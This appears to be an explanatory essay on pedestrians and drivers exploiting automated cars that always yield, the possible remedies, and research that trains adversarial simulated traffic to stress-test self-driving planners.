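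In the simplified game used to compute the policy, crossing second costs a driver about 2 cents. A punished round costs at least 8 cents, so pushing in is unprofitable except in the last round.

Six people in the experimental group and two in the control group never pushed in. The table shows what the others did.

| | Control | Experimental |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed in once | 0 | 14 |
| Pushed in more than once | 16 | 17 |

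The difference is statistically significant ($p = 0.0016$). More than half the drivers who were punished still pushed in again at least once, though many of them stopped after a few rounds. In the control group, drivers who discovered that the car would back off tended to push in at every opportunity. Only 32% of the control group called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of the experimental group, so they didn't think they had the right to go first.

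The punishing car also honked when someone pushed in and throughout the round of punishment, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing money from the effect of being honked at. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this. They say that people hadn't understood why the car behaved as it did without the horn, but that comments after the game mostly suggested the lost money had changed people's behaviour. Testing a car that honks but never retaliates would settle the question.

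Without restrictions, a car that maximised its own payoff in this game would always take the bridge first, even when the other driver had priority. Anyone using these methods to protect an automated car therefore also has to give it right-of-way rules.

### What happens on real roads

Evidence from outside the laboratory is patchier. *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle* (Camara, Dickinson and Fox, 2021) describes trials in European cities of automated minibuses that stopped whenever someone stepped in front of them. After a few days, some pedestrians seemed to have learned this and began stepping out on purpose, about once every three hours. This is good evidence that people discover the rule, but stopping a vehicle once every three hours is far from immobilizing it. Some of those pedestrians may also have acted more out of curiosity than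 to save time.

Drivers may adapt to automated vehicles even before they have any experience with them. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Shubham Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022; not the Soni of the pedestrian experiment) describes a test in the Netherlands in which 18 people drove their own cars on a quiet road alongside a test vehicle. The same professional drove the test vehicle throughout, but in some runs it carried a fake laser sensor and a sticker reading "Self-driving". When it looked automated, the participants were willing to pull out into significantly smaller gaps and left less room after overtaking it.

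Since the vehicle's driving was meant to be the same in both conditions, the label probably caused the difference. But the researchers had told participants beforehand how to recognise the automated version, and participants showed which gaps they would accept by lowering a hand rather than pulling out. People may well be bolder with a hand signal than with their own car, a problem the overtaking result doesn't have.

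Other studies suggest that the reaction depends on trust. Soni and colleagues cite a field test with 10 drivers in China, in which those who believed in the technology followed an automated vehicle more closely, while sceptics kept further back. They also cite a German simulator study in which drivers in a hurry were more likely to pull out in front of an automated car.

A pilot study by TRL, a British transport research organisation, found less adaptation. A few participants felt more confident about pulling out in front of an automated vehicle, but most decisions depended on the size of the gap. Road Safety GB's 2017 headline, *Majority of human drivers don’t ‘bully’ autonomous vehicles*, is accurate for that study, but the researchers attributed the result to people not yet knowing enough about such vehicles to take advantage of them, and drivers in San Francisco now know much more about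 them.

The best-documented cases involve harassment. Erin Griffith reported in The New York Times in March 2026 that a man had attacked a driverless Waymo taxi in San Francisco that January. He screamed at the three passengers, punched the windows, tried to lift the car and threatened to kill them for giving money to a robot. Waymo's support staff told the passengers that the company wouldn't direct the car away while someone was standing next to it. The car stayed for about six minutes, until cheering bystanders distracted the man and he moved far enough away for it to leave. A police report supported the passengers' account.

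In Los Angeles, five men on e-bikes surrounded another Waymo for about five minutes and demanded that the passenger open up. Griffith also describes a 2024 case in which two men stood in front of a car and harassed the woman inside. Waymo called the January attack a "rare occurrence". The service provided 15 million trips in 2025, and these individual cases don't show how often such incidents happen.

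These attackers exploited the same rule as a pedestrian in a hurry, but they gained from the passengers' fear or, in Los Angeles, perhaps from what they hoped to steal. The man in San Francisco was closer to the spiteful adversary that Damer and Gini describe, which tries to minimise the other player's payoff, than to their selfish one. Making it slower or less convenient to block a car would do little to discourage someone willing to spend six minutes punching the windows, though it might discourage a pedestrian who wants to save 5 seconds.

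Waymo has also made its cars less hesitant. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), the company's Chris Ludwick said that it wanted them to be "confidently assertive", that it needed this to operate more widely in San Francisco, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. One pedestrian described a Waymo that accelerated as soon as he had passed its front bumper. People have also reported Waymos making illegal U-turns and rolling through stop signs, according to electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025).

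Ludwick's explanation shows that excessive caution causes problems, but he doesn't say that people were exploiting it. A timid car can hold up traffic even when nobody is taking advantage of it, as when the Waymo described by Ren and colleagues got stuck because it misread other drivers' intentions. The change also isn't a threat, since a car that pulls away promptly once a pedestrian has cleared its path saves time even if it would still stop for anyone who stepped in front.

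### When yielding is simply correct

Some of what looks like exploitation is lawful. The drivers in the bridge experiment took a right of way that belonged to the car, but a pedestrian at a crosswalk often already has priority. Millard-Ball argues that people have been too frightened of cars to use it. In a podcast summarised in UCLA Luskin's *Millard-Ball on Programming Autonomous Vehicles for Safety*, he describes pedestrians who are confident that the car will yield "as it legally should". In that case, the passengers lose only time that they were not entitled to.

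This matters for choosing a remedy. A city might reasonably want to discourage people from stepping into moving traffic from between parked cars, but it has much less reason to help automated cars go ahead of pedestrians at marked crossings.

### Threatening not to stop

The most direct remedy is to make it uncertain whether the car will yield. Camara and Fox argue that if a car can only yield or drive on, it needs a small probability of causing a collision, because otherwise pedestrians have no reason to give way.

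In the one-shot example, a car could be programmed to brake for anyone who steps out, except with a probability of 6 in a million. If everyone understood this threat and were deterred by it, nobody would step out and nobody would get hurt. But some people step out because they are children, or drunk, or haven't seen the car. Suppose a fleet has a million such encounters a day and 1% of pedestrians step out regardless. The cars would, by design, fail to brake for about 22 people a year, none of whom could have responded to the threat.

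The law is unlikely to tolerate deliberate collisions. Camara and Fox themselves call them unethical and warn that a court might treat a resulting death as premeditated. A company could announce a threat that its cars wouldn't carry out, but the bluff would fail once somebody read the code, tested the cars or asked a regulator.

The model also predicts an unfair way of sharing the street. A collision does more harm to a pedestrian than to a car, and when Camara and Fox include this difference, the weaker party yields more often, so priority tends to go to whoever would suffer less in a crash. They note that the same logic can make it rational to buy a heavier car, which may lead others to do the same.

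### Smaller penalties

The same equations work with a milder penalty, provided the car applies it more often. Camara and Fox propose that the car make pushy pedestrians uncomfortable by entering their personal space, which a classification from the 1960s puts at 0.45 to 1.2 metres from the body. They also mention horns, as well as jets of water, which a Chinese province has reportedly used against jaywalkers.

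Entering someone's personal space safely is possible only at low speed. A car travelling at speed $v$, with reaction time $t$ and tyre friction $\mu$, needs a distance of

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

to stop, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With a reaction time of half a second and a friction coefficient of 0.7, the stopping distance reaches 1.2 metres at about 7 kilometres an hour. Above that speed, a car that came within 1.2 metres of someone in its path could no longer be sure of stopping. The method might suit a delivery robot on a pavement or a car creeping through a crowd. On an ordinary street, it would turn back into a threat of collision.

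The legal position is unsettled even for small penalties. Camara and Fox point out that there is almost no precedent for engineers deliberately designing a machine to harm members of the public. The penalties would also fall on people who aren't exploiting anything, because a car could mistake someone who crosses slowly due to age or disability for someone deliberately holding it up.

### Retaliating later

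The punishment in the bridge experiment avoids collisions, and the driver can escape it by following the rules. The punishment worked because the same two players met 20 times. On a city street, a driver who cuts in front of an automated car may not meet that car again for months. A fleet could solve this by sharing offenders' number plates among its cars, but then a private company would be recording offenders and deciding their punishment.

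Blocking a real bridge for 18 seconds would also delay the car's own passengers and everyone queuing behind either vehicle, and it might provoke the other driver into something more dangerous than pushing in. Cooper and colleagues leave open how such a policy would work alongside a production car's safety features. A short honk would avoid most of these problems, which is another reason to find out how much of the effect came from the horn.

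### Cameras and fines

If the law punishes people who exploit yielding cars, the cars don't have to. In theory, even a small chance of a fine would be enough. At the roughly $15 an hour paid in the bridge experiment, 5 seconds are worth about 2 cents, so a $50 fine would outweigh the gain if the chance of receiving it were above 1 in 2,400. Few people weigh fines so precisely, but the calculation shows that a city doesn't need the threat of injury to deter people from trying to save a few seconds.

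Automated cars already carry the cameras needed to identify people who exploit them, but identifying a pedestrian is harder than reading a number plate. Camara and Fox note that building a record of individuals would run into European rules on consent, and that guessing how people will behave from their age or sex might break equality laws. They also cite reports that Shenzhen, China, has tried using face recognition to send fines to jaywalkers. Such a system would monitor everyone on the street to save passengers a few seconds, which doesn't seem worth it.

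The case for cameras is much stronger when someone attacks a car. Punching windows and threatening passengers are serious acts, with victims who want the attacker identified. The man in the Los Angeles car said it reassured him that the cameras were recording. But recordings don't stop an attack in progress, and in San Francisco the police arrived after the car had left. SFist, a local news site, asks whether the car should have tried to get away even at the risk of hitting the attacker or a bystander. A more limited step would be to let remote staff move the car slowly when there is a clear path, though attackers could learn to block every path.

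### Changing the street, or accepting the delay

Cities could also keep people and cars apart, and Millard-Ball describes two opposite ways to do it. One is to remove crosswalks, put up fences along the pavement and enforce jaywalking laws more strictly. The other is to reserve central streets for pedestrians and have cars drop their passengers at the edge of the district. Both avoid deliberate threats and rely on measures that cities already use. Fences protect cars' speed but delay pedestrians, who have to walk further, while pedestrian streets delay passengers, who have to walk the last part of the journey.

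The remaining option is to let the cars yield and accept slower trips. This is the easiest policy to defend in law, and it is fair wherever pedestrians have priority. By the formula above, yielding delays a car only a little where people cross about every 10 seconds. Where they cross every second, cars would hardly move, and a city might decide to keep them out or install traffic lights.

Accepting delay carries one safety risk while people still drive most of the cars. Someone who has learned to step out in front of a Waymo may do the same in front of a human driver who isn't looking. In ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, researchers simulating streets with both automated and human-driven cars warn from their models that the difference in behaviour could even cause more crashes during the transition.

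## Adversarial traffic in tests of automated driving

Pedestrians who step out to save time are common enough to study on the street, but dangerous encounters between vehicles are rare. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* that a company would have to drive extremely long distances to prove a vehicle safe on public roads alone. Developers therefore do much of their testing in simulation, where the vehicle under test, called the *ego vehicle*, drives among simulated cars that need policies of their own.

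### Replayed and rule-based traffic

The simplest traffic is *replayed traffic*, in which each car follows the recorded path and speeds of a real car, whatever the ego vehicle does. It is realistic as long as the ego vehicle drives much like the recorded driver it replaces. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than that driver did, the car behind may run into it.

Rule-based cars do react. A common rule is the *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a car's acceleration under the model as

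$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(d^*/d)^2, \qquad \text{where } d^* = d_0 + vT + v\,\Delta v \,/\, (2\sqrt{ab}).$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ is its desired speed, $d$ is the gap to the car in front, and $\Delta v$ is how fast that gap is closing. The car speeds up when it is below $v_0$ and slows down when the gap is small compared with the desired gap $d^*$. The desired gap is the sum of a minimum distance $d_0$, the distance the car covers in a time $T$, and an extra margin when it is catching up with the car in front. The constants $a$ and $b$ set how hard the car normally accelerates and brakes, and $\delta$ controls how its acceleration fades as it approaches $v_0$.

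With $v_0 = 30$ metres per second, $T = 1.5$ seconds, $d_0 = 2$ metres, $a = b = 2$ metres per second squared, and $\delta = 4$, a car travelling at 20 metres per second accelerates at 1.6 metres per second squared on an empty road. Behind another car at the same speed, it settles at a gap of about 36 metres.

If the ego vehicle pulls in 10 metres ahead of this car at only 10 metres a second, the desired gap jumps to 82 metres and the formula gives a braking rate of 133 metres per second squared, more than ten times what tyres can deliver. If the simulator caps braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car still slows to the ego vehicle's speed with nearly 4 metres to spare, because it brakes instantly. A person who needed one second to react would close the whole gap before braking.

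A planner that trains in this traffic can learn that pushing in is safe, just as a pedestrian can when facing a car that always yields. Srinivasan and colleagues' reward for the ego vehicle makes this worse, because it penalises collisions and rewards speed but doesn't penalise forcing others to brake. Their rule-based cars also change lanes only if the car behind in the new lane won't have to brake harder than a set limit, so the ego vehicle gets no practice at dealing with being cut off.

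None of the studies in this section measures how much a planner relies on other cars' braking. One way would be to delay every simulated driver's reaction by a second and count the extra crashes. But published scores do show that the choice of script matters. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, list results on the difficult scenes of nuPlan, a benchmark that scores planners out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort:

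| Driver of the ego vehicle | Other cars don't react | Other cars react |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| PLUTO, a learned planner | 70.0 | 59.7 |
| Replay of the recorded human | 86.0 | 68.8 |

PLUTO beats PDM-Closed by 5 points among unreactive cars and loses to it by 15 among reactive ones. PDM-Closed may do better among reactive cars because they brake for it, which would be the reliance described above. It may also do worse among unreactive cars because they cause collisions with it. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

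### Training traffic to cause crashes

Srinivasan and colleagues tried to expose such weaknesses in three steps. They trained an ego vehicle with PPO among rule-based cars on a simulated highway. They then froze it and trained adversarial cars to make it crash, much as other researchers trained adversaries against frozen game-playing programs. Finally, they trained an ego vehicle among the adversaries. An adversary received the following reward:

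| Outcome | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|
| Only the ego vehicle collides | 1 |
| Both collide | 0.5 |
| Only the adversary collides | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The adversary earns a full point for forcing the ego vehicle to crash into something else and half a point for ramming it. If ramming is certain to succeed, the adversary should therefore ram the ego vehicle unless it has a better than even chance of forcing the other kind of crash.

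Srinivasan and colleagues report that the adversaries lowered the original ego vehicle's reward, and that the retrained vehicle earned more reward and survived longer among them. The evidence is thin because it comes from 100 runs on one simulated highway, and the paper shows the results only as graphs of reward and survival time, with no crash rates. The retrained vehicle also faced the kind of adversary it had trained against, so the evaluation doesn't show whether the improvement carries over to other adversaries. It also doesn't show whether retraining made the vehicle drive worse in ordinary traffic.

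### Any car can be rammed

An adversary with no restrictions could always cause a crash by driving into the ego vehicle at full speed. Every planner would fail such a test, so testers couldn't use it to tell good planners from bad ones. They therefore restrict the adversary in several ways, and each restriction allows different crashes.

One approach is to require realistic motion, either by limiting the adversary's acceleration and steering or by keeping it close to recorded driving. This rules out cars that leap sideways, but still allows a car to swerve across the centre line an instant before contact. Real cars can do this, and nobody could avoid the collision.

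Making the adversary obey traffic rules excludes that swerve, but it also excludes violations that tests should include. Real drivers run red lights, and a careful driver who sees this about to happen should brake. If simulated cars never broke the rules, developers wouldn't find out whether their planner would brake for a car running a red light.

The most useful restriction is to count only crashes that the ego vehicle should have avoided. *AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines this with limits on the adversaries' steering and acceleration. GPT-4o writes candidate reward functions, and a person picks the best one after checking the resulting crashes against written criteria for fault. In one highway test, 62% of the cases collected were still accidents for which the ego vehicle wasn't responsible, so developers couldn't learn about the planner's faults from them. Only 37% were the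 faulty left lane changes that the researchers wanted. They then trained a second reward model to tell the two apart, and the share of wanted crashes rose to 89%.

### CARS and the careful driver

Xiao and colleagues replace the human judge with a calculation. Their system, CARS, generates a crash and then reruns it with a different driver in the ego vehicle. The adversary repeats exactly the same path. The new driver follows the ego vehicle's original path too, but brakes according to a model of a "careful and competent" driver based on a United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping. CARS attributes the crash to the planner if

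$$C_{\text{planner}} = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad C_{\text{careful}} = 0,$$

where $C$ is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

To create the crashes, CARS scores the surrounding cars at every step and gives control to the one that poses the greatest threat. It switches only after another car has ranked highest for five steps in a row, which happened in 12 to 16% of runs. A generative model trained on recorded driving proposes the adversary's movements, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to approach and hit the ego vehicle. Xiao and colleagues compared CARS with three other generators on nuScenes, a set of recordings of urban traffic:

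| Generator | Crashes the careful driver would have avoided | Time steps with infeasible motion |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

Anyone who judged a planner by counting its crashes in STRIVE would blame it for many that the careful driver couldn't have prevented either. The share of crashes counted as avoidable also depends on the model of careful driving. Under two other models, 79.7% and 97.1% of the crashes in CARS were avoidable, and 73.8% were avoidable under all three.

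The paper describes CARS as optimising for attributable crashes, but the published formula rewards the adversary only for closing in on the ego vehicle and hitting it quickly. The high attribution rate may therefore come mainly from the adversary's realistic, sustained approach. When Xiao and colleagues simplified the part of the model that represents alternative manoeuvres, the rate fell to 45.2%.

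The calculation may count a crash as unavoidable when the planner should have steered away, because the careful driver can only brake. It may also count an unavoidable crash as avoidable, because the adversary, like replayed traffic, can't react when the careful driver brakes. A real aggressor might adjust and hit the careful driver too.

Xiao and colleagues didn't retrain any planner, so their work on CARS doesn't show whether retraining would make one more robust to unseen adversaries or in ordinary traffic. The attack itself did carry over to two other planners, against which the same adversary had attribution rates of 87.8% and 86.0% without further training. The rate was 76.4% on recordings from Chinese highways and 57.5% at German roundabouts, where braking alone is less likely to prevent a crash. The tests included only cars and similar vehicles, with no pedestrians or cyclists, and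 only one vehicle attacked at a time.

### ADV-0 and adversarial fine-tuning

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, which trains the ego vehicle and its adversary in alternation. The adversary's ideal choice of a path $Y$ in a scene $X$ is

$$P_{\text{adv}}(Y \mid X) \propto P_{\text{traffic}}(Y \mid X)\, e^{-J(Y)/\tau}.$$

Here $P_{\text{traffic}}$ is the probability that ordinary traffic takes that path, $J(Y)$ is the reward the ego vehicle would then earn, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the adversary favours harmful paths. This is the regularised reply described earlier for games, with recorded traffic as the reference policy. Suppose a car in ordinary traffic stays in its lane with probability 0.9, which gives the ego vehicle a reward of 50, and cuts in with probability 0.1, which gives it 30. The adversary then cuts in 45%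 of the time with $\tau = 10$ and 86% of the time with $\tau = 5$. It never takes a path that has zero probability in ordinary traffic.

A traffic model proposes a set of paths, and ADV-0 estimates the harm of each by comparing it with paths the ego vehicle drove recently. It then trains the model to prefer the more harmful of two paths, and repeats this as the ego vehicle improves. The estimate takes little compute because it ignores how the ego vehicle would react, but it misses some of the worst attacks. The ego vehicle's average reward was 29.9 against the paths ADV-0 chose, compared with 27.6 when the researchers simulated every candidate in full.

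Ego vehicles were trained with six reinforcement-learning algorithms, using five random seeds for each, in scenes from a Waymo dataset. The table gives average crash rates. The vehicles in the last column were trained without CAT, SAGE or the hand-written attacker.

| Traffic in the test | Trained on replay | Trained on hand-written attacks | Trained on CAT | Trained on ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
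| Replay | 20.9% | 20.1% | 18.3% | 15.9% |
| ADV-0 | 37.4% | 33.1% | 33.2% | 28.9% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 31.1% | 31.3% | 27.1% |
| SAGE | 33.9% | 31.2% | 30.7% | 26.3% |
| Hand-written attacks | 31.0% | 27.9% | 26.1% | 21.7% |

The gains held against all three unseen adversaries and in ordinary replayed traffic. Fine-tuning with ADV-0 also helped two planners that had learned from recordings, cutting PlanTF's crash rate from 35.7% to 26.3% and SMART's from 39.6% to 30.5%. But even the best vehicles in the table crashed in about one in six ordinary scenes, so none was close to roadworthy.

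Causing many crashes doesn't seem to make an adversary good to train against. In a separate test, the hand-written attacker hit a PPO-trained vehicle in 70% of scenes, compared with 41% for ADV-0, yet training against the hand-written attacker helped less. This comparison is weak evidence, because the hand-written attacker caused fewer crashes than ADV-0 in the tests above.

The researchers also tested the vehicles on rare, dangerous scenes from real recordings. With reactive traffic, the near-miss rate was 63.5% for vehicles trained with ADV-0, compared with 89.5% for those trained on replay. Near misses exclude collisions, so a vehicle could in principle lower this rate by crashing instead. That explanation is less likely because the average minimum time to collision was also longer for the ADV-0 vehicles, at 0.99 seconds compared with 0.59.

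ADV-0's adversary is designed to reduce the ego vehicle's whole reward, including progress and comfort, so that training also covers failures such as stalling at a junction. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue for rewarding the adversary only for collisions, because otherwise it may learn only to make the ride slow or uncomfortable. Their adversary alters the ego vehicle's observations rather than driving another car.

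### World models as adversaries

Many recent planners include a *world model*, a network that predicts how surrounding traffic will move. Nie and colleagues use this network to generate adversarial traffic. They add a switch that sets each car to drive normally or attack, and they let at most two cars attack in any scene.

When two cars attack together, the training method has to work out how much each contributed. It does this by switching one attacker back to normal driving and rerunning the scene. If $U(A)$ is the ego vehicle's score when the cars in $A$ attack, car $i$ gets credit for

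$$\Delta_i = U(A \setminus \{i\}) - U(A).$$

Suppose the ego vehicle scores 0.9 when neither of two cars attacks, 0.8 when either attacks alone, and 0.5 when both attack. The method credits each attacker with 0.3, the drop from 0.8 to 0.5, although either alone would lower the score by only 0.1. It also rewards both for their combined effect of 0.4.

Nie and colleagues then froze the adversary and fine-tuned the planner Plan-R1 against it. They gave extra weight to attacks in which the planner did worse than its original version, and penalised the planner for driving differently or worse in normal traffic. The table compares scores on nuPlan and on InterPlan, a benchmark with more demanding interactions.

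| Test | Plan-R1 | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, hard scenes, others don't react | 77.45 | 80.05 |
| nuPlan, hard scenes, others react | 77.20 | 78.48 |
| nuPlan, random scenes, others react | 90.04 | 90.71 |
| InterPlan | 56.64 | 58.74 |
| InterPlan, rare situations | 34.89 | 40.70 |

On random scenes with unreactive traffic, the score changed by only 0.01. The planner therefore kept its ability in ordinary traffic, apparently because of the penalty. Without the penalty, the score on random scenes with reactive traffic was 88.60, below the planner's starting score, while the hard-scene score with unreactive traffic was slightly higher at 80.20. Some of the gain extended to InterPlan, where difficult situations are created by other means. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner, still did better there, with 69.64 overall and 45.93 in rare situations.

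The evidence on unseen adversaries is weaker. Nie and colleagues tested seven planners in traffic controlled by a held-out version of their adversary. Compared with normal traffic, the fine-tuned planner lost 3.14 points and Plan-R1 lost 4.15. The smaller loss may not reflect greater robustness, because the adversary had learned its attacks against Plan-R1, and the other five planners, which had no adversarial training, all lost less than the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned planner scored highest under attack, at 74.53, mainly because it also scored highest in normal traffic.

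The attacks in this test mostly reduced the planners' progress and shortened their times to collision. Two of the seven planners had slightly better collision scores under attack. These results fit the concern Fan and colleagues raise about adversaries that attack the whole reward.

A stricter test of either method would train a new adversary from scratch against the finished planner. KataGo's defences did well against familiar adversaries but failed against newly trained ones. ADV-0 and the world-model study aren't fully independent evidence, since Wei Ma and Jian Sun co-wrote both.

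### Drivers who hide their intentions

Other road users can also mislead a planner that infers their intentions. For instance, Dai and colleagues' lane-changing planner edges over to see whether a driver will yield, but the driver could appear to give way and then accelerate.

In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) have the car plan for how its estimate of another road user might change. In their example, a car approaches a person who may be a pedestrian or riding a Segway. A pedestrian can move across the road in either direction at up to 2 metres a second, while a Segway can reach 8 metres a second but moves in only one direction. The car keeps a probability for each type and updates it as it observes the person.

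Let $z$ combine the positions of both parties with the car's current beliefs. Leaving out random disturbances, Hu and colleagues define the value of $z$ as

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{g(z),\ \max\big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{u}\ \min_{o \in O(z)} V(z')\big\}\Big\}.$$

The margin $g$ is negative if the car crashes or leaves the road, and $\ell$ is at least zero once the car reaches its goal. The car chooses $u$, the person chooses $o$, and $z'$ is the next situation, including the updated beliefs. If $V(z)$ is at least zero, the car can reach its goal safely against the worst sequence of actions in $O(z)$, including actions meant to mislead it.

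The set $O(z)$ contains every movement available to any type to which the car assigns a high enough probability, for example at least 20%. If the car assigns a probability of only 5% to a Segway, it doesn't guard against a sudden dash at 8 metres a second on the next step. But it does allow for the possibility that the person will first act in a way that raises this probability and then dash.

In one simulated run, the person alternated between moving like a pedestrian and moving like a Segway rider, to make it hard for the car to tell which they were. The car had to determine which to get past, so it steered left to test the person's response. The person moved in the direction that a Segway couldn't, which identified them as a pedestrian, and the car then turned right and passed safely in front of them.

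Hu and colleagues compared this planner with three others in 1,000 simulated scenes for each kind of behaviour. The table shows the share of scenes that ended in a collision or with the car off the road.

| Person's behaviour | Assumes the likeliest type | Ignores unlikely types | Guards against every type | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for a goal, with some noise | 10.3% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 0.5% |
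| Attacks without using the car's beliefs | 5.2% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| Attacks using the car's beliefs | 40.7% | 31.2% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| Same, and may act as a type the car has set aside | 62.5% | 51.3% | 8.1% | 36.4% |

Deception made an attacker far more dangerous to planners that rely on their current beliefs. The Deception Game planner handled deception well, but its failure rate rose more than sixfold when the person did something whose probability fell below the planner's threshold for guarding against it. This threshold works like the trust parameter in a restricted Nash response. Lowering it protects the car from more surprises, and at zero the car guards against every type.

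The planner that guards against every type failed to reach its goal within 10 seconds, or crashed, in 55 to 85% of scenes, which is close to the freezing robot problem. Its crashes also show the limits of learned solutions, since a perfect version would have avoided every preventable crash. In a simpler version that Hu and colleagues could solve numerically, it never crashed. The Deception Game planner also never crashed when its assumption held, and it finished in 4.7 seconds on average instead of 6.3. When the assumption failed, it crashed in 3.3% of scenes. All these results come from simulations in which the people followed programmed or trained policies.

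### Failure under attack, exploitability and road risk

Exploitability assumes the best possible adversary, whereas the crash rate in a traffic test depends on the adversary that training happened to find, within limits the tester chose. In one of Qiu and colleagues' highway tests, the same planner made a faulty left lane change and crashed in 34% of runs against one team of two adversaries and in 100% against another, because the researchers had trained the two teams differently.

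Exploitability also subtracts the game value. Traffic has no agreed equivalent, because it isn't zero-sum and nobody knows how often a perfect driver would crash against the same adversary. The careful driver in CARS provides a baseline, but it represents competent braking rather than the best possible driving. The 88.7% for CARS is also a share of crashes, not of runs, so a planner that crashed once in a thousand runs could have the same figure as one that crashed in half of them.

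Crash risk on the road depends on how often each situation arises. If $f(s)$ is the number of times situation $s$ comes up per kilometre, the expected number of crashes per kilometre is

$$R = \sum_s f(s)\,P(\text{crash} \mid s).$$

An adversarial test estimates the probability of a crash in the situations the adversary seeks out, but not how often those situations occur, $f(s)$. Suppose a planner crashes in 40% of attacks. If such encounters happen once every 10 million kilometres, they cause a crash every 25 million kilometres on average, but if they happen once every 100 million kilometres, they cause one only every 250 million.

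One could correct the crash rate in adversarial tests by knowing how often real drivers make the same manoeuvres. If an adversary cut in 100 times as often as real drivers do in the same situation, each resulting crash would count as a hundredth of one. ADV-0's traffic model assigns a probability to every path it proposes, but the correction depends on the probabilities of rare manoeuvres, for which the model has the least data.

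The ADV-0 paper does offer a mathematical link to real driving. It proves, under certain assumptions, that the ego vehicle's expected reward in real traffic is at least its reward under attack minus

$$\frac{\gamma V_{\max}\sqrt 2}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the highest total reward the vehicle can expect, $\gamma$ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the current one, and $D$ measures how far the adversary departs from ordinary traffic. With a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, the amount subtracted is already larger than $V_{\max}$ once $D$ exceeds about 0.00005. An adversary that differed enough from ordinary traffic to be useful would almost certainly pass that point, and the bound would then guarantee nothing. It also concerns total reward, which mixes crashes with progress, so even a tight bound wouldn't give a crash rate.
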